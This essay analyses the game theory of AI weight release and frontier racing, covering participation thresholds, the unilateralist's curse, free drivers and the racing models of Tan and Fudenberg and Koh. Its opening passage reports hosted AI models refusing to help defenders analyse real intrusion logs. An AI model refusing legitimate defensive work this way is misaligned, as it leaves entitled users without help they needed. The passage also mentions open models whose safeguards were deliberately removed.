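After the intrusion into Hugging Face, the company's own defenders ran into the problem Commey describes. They tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The defenders finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but restrictions can obstruct a capable defender who is responding to an intrusion. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep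 a vetted model of their own in reserve, but did not conclude that providers should remove the safeguards.

Withholding weights may also cost a company nothing. A company that hosts its model earns subscriptions and keeps customers dependent on it, so it may restrict access more than is good for society. A company that publishes weights to undercut a rival's product or set a technical standard has the opposite incentive. The sign of c can therefore differ between the two companies, and anyone seeking an agreement to keep weights private mainly has to persuade the companies whose business depends on publishing them.

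### Agreements that wait for enough members

In the basic game, a developer can hold and still gain nothing if too few others do. Palfrey and Rosenthal also study a version in which contributors get their money back if too few people contribute. The equivalent in a treaty is a *minimum-participation clause*, which binds nobody until a set number of members have joined.

When safety needs all five developers, such a clause removes the stag hunt's central difficulty. A developer that signs gets 8 if everyone else signs and 0 otherwise, while one that refuses always gets 0. Signing can never leave a developer worse off, so it no longer needs to be 67 percent confident in the others.

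When safety needs only three of the five developers, a clause that takes effect with three signatures helps less. It removes the tipping point at 24 percent, because signers lose nothing if the attempt fails. But each developer still hopes three others will sign so that it doesn't have to. In the best mixed equilibrium, the probability of signing rises from 76 to 77 percent, and the chance of success stays at about 91 percent.

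The drafters could require all five signatures even though three would be enough. Every signature would then be decisive, and the developers would no longer compete over who may release. But two developers would hold unnecessarily, and each of the five would have a veto. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing whatever happens, all five sign only 59 percent of the time. The veto may not be credible, since four willing developers would have good reason to write a new agreement without the fifth.

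The best-known success with a participation threshold is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. According to Anomaly's (2009) *Book Review* of Barrett's work, once a quorum had signed, the protocol imposed trade sanctions on countries that did not comply. The quorum reassured countries that they would not be acting alone, and the sanctions discouraged them from leaving the work to others. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, leaving more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing.

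Anomaly thinks this account is incomplete because the costs were so different. Cheap substitutes existed for the gases that damage the ozone layer, but not for fossil fuels. In terms of cost, an agreement to withhold a highly profitable AI capability may resemble Kyoto more than Montreal, even with a well-drafted clause.

Enforcement matters most when an agreement has more members than it needs. Each of exactly three holders is pivotal and wants to stay, but if there are four, any one of them gains 2 by leaving. In models of environmental treaties, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains, a partial remedy is that the coalition can do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards membership and punishes departure. The punishment also hurts the remaining members, and with AI some of the harm would be permanent if those members responded by publishing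 weights.

Conditional pledges apply the same idea without a treaty. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed AI systems that might design their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* adds that the other labs' restraint would have to be verifiable, and that Anthropic did not promise to stop alone.

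Such a promise protects Anthropic from holding alone, but "several" doesn't specify a threshold, so no other lab can work out how likely its agreement is to complete the group. Naming the labs, or at least the number required, would make the pledge much more useful. Uncertainty about where the danger begins causes a similar problem. For climate tipping points, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that collective action may require fairly precise knowledge of the threshold.

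An online proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, specifies the structure but leaves the numbers blank. Researchers would promise to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. Within each lab this is a threshold game, but across labs it is a weakest-link game, because one lab with too few signatures prevents the stoppage everywhere. The rule protects researchers from weakening their own employer while a rival carries on, but it also lets the least willing workforce block the stoppage.

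It seems that many people might consider such a pledge. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. But signing it did not commit anyone to stop work, so it is weak evidence of how many would make that sacrifice.

A pledge also has to be binding once its condition is met. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to match one another's emission cuts. If they can go back on their promises, emissions stay at their original level. Yet a firmer agreement carries more legal risk for companies. A minimum-participation clause is an agreement between competitors, and Lawfare explains that the main kind of case under US competition law requires one, so a lab pausing on its own raises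 little concern.

Timing is another weakness. No developer has to hold back while signatures are coming in, and one may publish its weights before the last signature arrives. A short interim freeze would close this gap, but developers would again be holding back before they knew that enough others would join.

### Finding the pivotal developers

When developers release at different rates, which ones hold matters more than how many. Suppose one developer releases at a rate of three a year and four others at a rate of 0.5 each. The average wait for the first release is 73 days. Persuading one of the slow developers to hold adds 8 days, while persuading the fast one adds 110. A government with limited money or influence should start with the fast one, even if the others are easier to persuade.

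It can be hard to identify the pivotal developers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts technology companies, universities, states and open-source communities among the relevant actors and describes their number as large and growing. This is a problem for any plan that depends on a permanent agreement among a few labs, but less so for a temporary agreement, because most of these actors cannot yet match the newest models. If the lag of four to seven months is a fair guide, a handful of leading labs could be pivotal for about that long after a new capability appears. An agreement would then have to include the developers that had caught up.

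Governments can try to keep the group small by restricting advanced chips. Commey notes that American controls can delay a Chinese laboratory's next model but do not prevent the laboratory from releasing the weights of an existing one. The laboratory is the pivotal actor for that existing model, and the remaining options are to persuade it, pay it or bring it into the agreement before it publishes the weights.

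## The case for a problem of judgement: the most optimistic actor decides

A laboratory may publish dangerous weights because it sincerely but wrongly thinks that publication will do more good than harm, rather than because it puts profit first or is racing a rival. People who treat release as a problem of judgement expect such mistakes to make release too frequent even if every developer wants only the common good.

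When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the actor with the most favourable opinion of it decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

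### One optimist in five

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, release has a true value V to the world, which is the same whoever releases and is negative if release does more harm than good. Each of n actors estimates V with a random error and releases if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

Let p be the chance that an actor's error is large enough to make a harmful release look good. All n actors avoid this mistake with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them releases is

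1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, each actor's chance of wrongly thinking a harmful capability beneficial, is 10 percent, at least one of five actors releases it 41 percent of the time. For the same chance of error, the table also shows the opposite mistake, in which a beneficial capability stays unreleased because every actor wrongly thinks it harmful.

| Actors able to release | A harmful capability gets out | A beneficial capability stays unreleased |
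|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 0% |

None of these actors is biased. The average of their estimates is probably close to the truth, but the highest estimate is probably too high, and it tends to rise as more actors join.

The chance of release also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, the chance that at least one of five actors releases is 58 percent. If V is −2, the chance falls to 11 percent. The curse is therefore most serious when the harm is no larger than the typical error, and estimates of what people will do with a new AI capability can easily have errors that large.

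Real developers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the risk depends more on the number of separate judgements than on the number of developers. If all five rely on the same safety test, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where their errors always coincide, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41 percent back to 10.

### Discussion, adjustment and deference

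Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. An actor that cares about the common good and could release alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group no longer releases too often. They describe three ways to follow it: discussing the decision with the group, adjusting one's own threshold for release, and deferring to the group.

Discussion means sharing evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. This is a sensible start, but a developer may not know who else has the capability, and describing it could give away the dangerous information. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

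An actor can adjust its threshold without talking to anyone. The reasoning comes from auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins and has therefore probably overestimated the item's value, a problem economists call the *winner's curse*. A careful bidder asks what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it less, and bids that amount. A developer should similarly ask what release would be worth if every other developer had decided against it. Its decision changes the outcome only in that case, because otherwise another developer releases anyway.

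Suppose the true values of possible releases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the actors' estimates. With two actors, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54. An estimate of 0.54 alone suggests a true value of 0.27, because errors vary as much as true values do. But the actor's choice matters only if the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, and given that, the expected value of release is zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to about 1.

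People tend to adjust too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the results of an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers bid for an item whose value only the seller knew. In the version with a winner's curse, a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3.00, but the average bid was 3.78. In a version where the same mistake makes bids too low, the average was 0.74 instead of about 1.00. Developers may do even worse, because a buyer who overpays loses their own money, while most of the harm from a mistaken release falls on others.

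Deference means following a group rule whatever one privately thinks. The actors could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or release only with government approval. If they cannot communicate, each could release only if it thinks a majority would vote for release. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists decided together to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They waited until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on safety guidelines.

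*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, contains an example that helps to compare the rules. Each actor sees either a green light for release or a red light against it, and each light is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five actors, half of all possible releases are good, and a good release is worth 1 and a harmful one −1.

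| Rule | Good releases that happen | Harmful releases that happen | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor releases if its light is green | 99.9% | 76% | 0.12 |
| Each actor with a green light releases 43% of the time | 86% | 43% | 0.21 |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Majority vote | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |
| All five must approve | 24% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

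The 43 percent is the best the actors can do if they use the same strategy and cannot communicate. Even letting the tallest actor decide would do better here, though Bostrom and colleagues reject that rule as impractical. A majority vote does best because it uses the information from all five lights.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Actors that thought a capability too dangerous may never have built it, so a vote among those able to release it leans towards release. The public would bear much of the harm, but outsiders may be unable to judge a secret capability without learning the secret. National rules do not solve the problem between countries, since the country most in favour of release can still allow it.

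### The free driver

So far the actors have disagreed only about the facts. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) is about countries that want different things. Its example is solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on each other's efforts. But solar geoengineering is so cheap that one country, the *free driver*, could do it alone and set the level of cooling for everyone.

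In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred level of cooling. Each of its citizens loses λ for every unit above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4. Any country can add cooling particles but none can remove them, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the level.

Publishing weights is similar, because it costs a developer very little once the model exists. Suppose five developers with equal votes disagree about how capable a model anyone should be allowed to publish. On some scale, their preferred limits are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Without a rule, the limit is in effect 10, and with λ at 3/4 their losses add up to 25.5. The best limit is 1, where they add up to 3.75.

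Weitzman proves that a vote can find this best level. Raising the limit slightly increases the loss by λ for everyone who already thinks it high enough and reduces it by 1 − λ for everyone who wants it higher. The total loss falls only if the share who want a higher limit is greater than λ. With λ = 3/4, the rule should therefore require a three-quarters majority to raise the limit and let one quarter lower it. In the example, four of the five would vote to raise the limit from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to raise it from 1 to 2, so it would stay at 1.

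The result depends on everyone having the same λ and caring equally strongly. If the developer that wants 10 loses ten times as much per unit as the others, the best limit is 3, but the vote still gives 1. Weitzman also admits he has no good answer to why countries would accept such a vote. The rule is also weaker for published weights, because a quarter of the voters can lower the limit for future models but cannot recall a model that is already out. The first vote to allow a given capability therefore matters much more than later votes.

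Discussion can resolve a disagreement about facts, but it may not help with a free driver, who may fully understand the consequences and want them.

### Who catches the mistake

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to find side effects. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong considers the curse important mainly for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

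Published weights fit that description well. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that developers decide on open-weight releases by their own judgement, without shared standards. It adds that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody gets a later chance to stop it. Armstrong's objection is stronger for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can still correct a mistake.

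### Mavericks who were right

Many people now admired for acting alone did so against the opinion of their time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to conform already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would slow progress even more.

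Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, he would probably have concluded that he should not leak them. In the 2013 version of their paper, they call it embarrassing for the argument that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. The curse may also have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but it no longer has this benefit if that deference has weakened. AI companies seem to be under little pressure to defer, since investors and customers reward them for releasing new models.

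The historical cases also differ from the model. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's idea of the common good, and a commenter on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. A hospital that tried handwashing could stop if it didn't work. The post also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, but not passing on the alarm was closer to holding than to releasing. These cases are therefore weak evidence about irreversible releases by well-meaning actors. They are better evidence for protecting dissent, which also gives a group more independent opinions to combine. Another commenter recommends that people think independently but act together.

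Cooperation can also make a powerful group more powerful. The 2013 version gives the example of a criminal cartel, which is less dangerous to society if its bosses struggle to cooperate. A vote among the leading AI laboratories could similarly protect their businesses from competitors, which is a good reason to give outsiders a say.

### When anyone can block

If every actor has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. If five actors each independently have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a good release for a bad one, at least one of them will block it 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A member that wants only the common good should therefore hesitate before blocking a resolution alone.

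In the example with the lights, a unanimity rule is no better on average than letting everyone act alone. That changes if harmful releases do much more damage than good ones do good. Three green lights and two red ones make a release three times as likely to be good as harmful, so a majority vote is good enough if a harmful release is up to three times as bad as a good one is good. If it is 3 to 27 times as bad, at least four of the five actors should have to approve, and if it is 27 to 243 times as bad, all five should. Beyond that, even five green lights are too little evidence for release. A supermajority can therefore make sense even when the actors want the same thing, but giving each of them a veto makes sense only for capabilities that could do enormous harm.

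### Whether others can stop a free driver

Weitzman assumes that a free driver faces no resistance. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises the model for ignoring sanctions and counter-geoengineering, in which other countries cancel the cooling. Heyen et al. (2018) include counter-geoengineering in their own model and find that the free driver can no longer be sure of getting the outcome it wants. The countries either agree to a moratorium or escalate, with some cooling the planet while others undo the cooling. Escalation leaves them worse off overall.

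Such threats are less effective against published weights. A geoengineering programme has to continue for years, so opponents have time to see it and respond. A developer can upload weights in a day, and no counter-release can remove the capability. Sanctions could still deter a developer that expects them and has something to lose. But a developer that is sure it is helping everyone may accept the punishment, much as Ellsberg risked prison. Threats may work better against a hosted service, which its developer can still shut down.

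### Telling error from self-interest

A dispute in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an honest estimate from a convenient one. It began when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, then asked the American government in a joint letter to leave such models unrestricted. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models strengthen defence because many teams can use them to find and fix weaknesses.

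Anthropic replied that open models might just as easily help attackers more than defenders. In a statement written in Amodei's voice, it warned that AI might quickly turn dangerous viruses into weapons, while a defence could take years to put in place. It opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

Both positions suit the companies that hold them, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate. But a match between opinion and business is weak evidence of motive, because people who trust open release are also more likely to build a company around it. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, yet they signed the letter.

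People can honestly disagree about whether a release would be good or bad on balance, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Commey lists six, including how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes and how many attackers could act only with a public release.

A developer's response to new evidence reveals more about its motives. An honestly mistaken developer should change its plans after a bad test result. If it keeps finding new reasons to release, it is probably following its interests. This is easier to judge if the developer says in advance what would change its mind. Commey recommends a written record of the evidence behind each release decision and of what would reopen it.

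The physicist Joseph Rotblat seems to have made an honest error. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, but at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

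Another useful test would be to compare the same developer's decisions when release would make money and when it would lose money. Honest errors should be about as common in both cases. If a company underestimates the danger only when release is profitable, self-interest is the better explanation, even if its staff sincerely believe the estimates.

Error and self-interest can also occur together. In January 2018, scientists published a method for making the horsepox virus from scratch. Their sponsor, the company Tonix, said the work would help to develop a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, warned that the method makes it easier to create smallpox and judged that the benefits did not justify the risk. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* found the case for the work weaker than it appeared,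 and noted that the journal's committee on dangerous research had not challenged the company's claims. The committee had no commercial stake in the vaccine, so its approval looks more like an error of judgement than self-interest. But it relied on a description of the benefits from Tonix, which did have a stake, so its opinion was not fully independent. A vote among several such committees would do little to correct the mistake unless some of them assessed the benefits independently.

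## The case for a timing game: when to release, and who sees it

Two developers may agree that a capability will one day be worth releasing but still compete over when to release it. In most of the games so far, each actor chooses once whether to release or hold, without seeing the other's choice. Analysts who prefer timing games think this leaves out the most important decisions, which are when to release and how to respond once a rival has released. A developer that holds in March can still release in April, and its choice may depend on what it has learned about its rival by then.

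In a *preemption game*, each actor moves early because moving second leaves it worse off. In a *war of attrition*, each actor waits for the other to give way. An AI race can involve both, since developers may hurry to get ahead and later each wait for the other to stop.

### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan considers two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the other state gets a share s. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each state loses D, regardless of which one deployed.

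| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader (deploys first) | (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| Follower | sπV − (1 − π)D |

To find the point at which a state becomes willing to deploy, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V = I/[π(1 − 2s)].

Above this value, each state would rather lead than follow, however large D is. Suppose I is 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 5, and the follower gets none of it.

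| | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −1 | −17 |
| Follower's payoff | −4 | −20 |
| Gain from leading | 3 | 3 |

The larger catastrophe makes both leading and following much worse but leaves the gain from leading unchanged. A state therefore deploys, even though it would have been better off, with a payoff of 0, if nobody had. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With D at 20, it runs from 1.25, above which leading is better than following, to 6.25, above which deploying is better than nobody deploying. With D at 100, the upper limit rises to 26.25.

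If V is growing, each state has a reason to deploy before the other, even though both lose from deployment. Both know that deploying alone will be worthwhile once V passes 6.25, so each wants to move just before the other, at 6.2. The other then wants to move at 6.1, and the same reasoning continues down to 1.25. At that point leading is no better than following, and each state expects −4.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan calls it a delusion to expect deterrence to work for AGI.

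### What the cancellation depends on

The follower's payoff includes the full risk of catastrophe only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, the state's expected loss from catastrophe when it waits is q(1 − π)D instead of (1 − π)D, and the risk no longer cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting. A bigger catastrophe therefore does deter a state that thinks its rival might not deploy. In the example, the state should deploy if q is above 25 percent when D is 20, but only if q is above 85 percent when D is 100.

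Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from the choice of whether to start one. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a large enough shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan thinks that model describes the choice of whether to start a race, and that once a race has begun, a rival's acceleration is the default.

Yet two states in the suicide region are also in a stag hunt if they choose only once. With D at 20, T is −1, R is 0 and S is −4. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, P is −2.5. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium, but it breaks down when the states expect V to keep growing until deploying alone gives a better payoff than restraint. A very large D can prevent this. If D is 100 and both states are sure that V will never reach 26.25, neither has a reason to deploy alone, so neither has to fear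 that the other will.

The cancellation also requires both states to have equally safe AI. If a state thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, leading reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by a tenth of D. With D at 20, this reduction is worth 2, more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people who most fear a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

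For these reasons, Tan expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", not to slow the race and says it might speed it up. This follows if each side is certain the other will deploy. If they are uncertain, a warning shot that raises their estimates of D could make both wait, particularly if each also sees that the other is alarmed.

### Racing until the danger outgrows the profit

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two racing firms would stop improving their technology. Each firm improves at a constant speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still improving, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they keep their current profits without further risk. Here, continuing represents releasing a capability, and stopping represents holding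 it back.

Once its rival has stopped, a firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits a little but risks losing them all. It should therefore continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. If profits grow by 8 percent a year, the firm continues while the hazard is 5 percent and stops when it reaches 8 percent.

This comparison limits how far the race can go if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose two firms are tied at the point where the hazard has just caught up with the profit growth that either could get by continuing alone. If one stops, the other sees it and no longer has a reason to continue. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither goes beyond this point. The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would, because under the model's assumptions a rival's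 progress never weakens a firm's incentive to improve its own technology.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises the market's value to it at a rate of 30 percent per unit of time. A firm that moves ahead from a tie also gains market share, which adds another 50 percent. The hazard starts at 20 percent and grows at 40 percent per unit of time, so it reaches 80 percent, the sum of the two gains, after ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 units of time. The table shows when the race ends and how likely a disaster is by then, calculated from their formulas.

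| Case | Race ends after | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Firms split the market equally whatever they do | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit with competition for market share | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit with competition for market share | 3.5 | 78% |

For these values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper limit. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even when perfect visibility ends a race, it may not end it early. Most of the danger in the last row comes from competition for market share, which adds nothing to the firms' combined profits.

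The result differs from Tan's because a firm in this model can respond to its rival, whereas in Tan's the first deployment settles the outcome. When one firm stops, it sends a signal to the other, which then stops too because it would rather stop than continue alone.

### Slow news and the war of attrition

Because a firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates.

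In another of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent per unit of time, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard is 100 percent, which means that a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. Measured in units of current profit per period, a firm can expect:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
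|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and the rival never notices | 0.74 |

If the rival will stop as soon as the news reaches it, stopping first is worth the risk when the average delay is below 15 units of time. The disaster arrives after one unit on average, so with a delay of 15 the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. Even that chance is enough, because the firm has very little to lose by leaving this race and a lot to gain if the rival follows.

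When news travels more slowly than this, two firms that expect each other to race forever will both do so, and disaster is certain. They could still stop if they expected each other to. When news travels faster, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they face a war of attrition. With an average delay of a tenth of a unit of time, the firm that stops second gets a payoff of about 9.5 and the firm that stops first gets about 8.9. But every tenth of a unit that both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.75. The advantage of stopping second is therefore too small to justify a long wait, and it shrinks further as news speeds up.

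### Three zones of trust

So far each firm has been sure that the other would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect each other of being hardliners who will never stop. With the same payoffs and an average delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
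| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Two rational firms may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms become less likely to race until disaster as trust rises |

In the middle zone, firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither would stop first. In the highest zone, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50 percent trust, the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is at most 4 percent. Such a low level of trust is enough in this example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

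Faster news can also undo an agreement. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes an average of 2 units of time to reach its rival, two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date. With an average delay of 1 unit they cannot, because each would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. With a delay of half a unit, cooperation becomes possible again because the news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. But if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 5 percent, even instant news does not help.

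Real developers are unlikely to know these probabilities well enough to tell which zone they are in. In practice, a modest improvement in monitoring can probably backfire if nobody is prepared to stop first, and an agreement should probably include a way for both sides to stop at the same time.

### Racing or pacing when firms can resume

Stopping ends the danger in most of *Racing to Ruin*. This fits an experiment that might get out of control better than it fits published weights, which other people can go on misusing after every developer has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh briefly examine risk that persists in this way. A firm then has to live with the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so it considers only how much more danger it would add. The firm stops when its profit growth falls to

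(increase in the hazard per unit of time)/(discount rate + hazard).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and the hazard rises by 1 percentage point per unit of time. If the hazard is already 5 percent, a firm continues only if its profits would grow by more than 10 percent. If the hazard is already 15 percent, it continues for anything above 5 percent, because it has less expected future profit to lose. Past releases can therefore make firms more reckless about the next one by raising the hazard.

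*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that race or keep pace with advancing safety knowledge. Their speeds run from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Firms can resume after pausing, but if capability gets ahead of safety, the hazard lasts until safety catches up, even during a pause.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If two tied firms both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If they both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ, the two options are worth the following multiples of current profit:

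| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Both pace | 1/[r − g(α − β)] |
| Both race | 1/[r + λ − (α − β)] |

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

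Suppose safety advances at half speed, so g = 0.5, and racing together raises profits at a rate of 10 percent, so α − β = 0.10. The firms then earn at least as much by pacing if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 percent per unit of time. With a discount rate of 12 percent, pacing is worth 14.3 times current profit. Racing is worth 20 times current profit at a hazard of 3 percent, 14.3 times at 5 percent, and 10 times at 8 percent.

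The firms may race even when the effective hazard is above 5 percent, because a leader that slows down alone gives up growth and gets no restraint from its rival in return. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 8 percent if α is 0.16 and β is 0.06. Below 5 percent, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 5 and 8 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. Above 8 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but a permanent race is not.

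A firm gives up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2 percent. This supports doing safety research even if firms use it to develop faster, though firms in the model don't choose how much safety research to do.

The 5 percent cutoff is unsafe. A hazard that stayed at 5 percent for ten units of time would give a 39 percent chance of disaster. The firms in the model tolerate this risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to other people, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

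If capability starts far ahead of safety, the firms race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace, because the wait for safety to catch up would be long and dangerous. An agreement to pace may therefore be possible only early on.

### A lead that nobody can see

Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a rival responds late to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's capability stays secret for a period L, until the firm deploys it. A cheater then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and keeps that lead even if both race afterward.

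The table continues the example and shows the longest secret period that still allows pacing.

| Hazard | Longest secret period |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing cannot last even without secrecy |
| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 5.4 units of time |
| 7% | 14.1 units of time |
| 8% or more | Any length |

The effect of secrecy depends on whether the rates are annual or monthly. If they are annual, a six-month delay matters only when the hazard is between 5 and about 5.1 percent. If they are monthly, the same delay would prevent pacing at a 6 percent hazard. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when capabilities and profits change quickly.

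The table may still understate the problem, because it leaves out any effect a capability has on profits or risk before the firm deploys it. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release, since companies can use their best systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. A hidden lead could then grow on its own. The hidden system could also cause a disaster before any rival knew about it.

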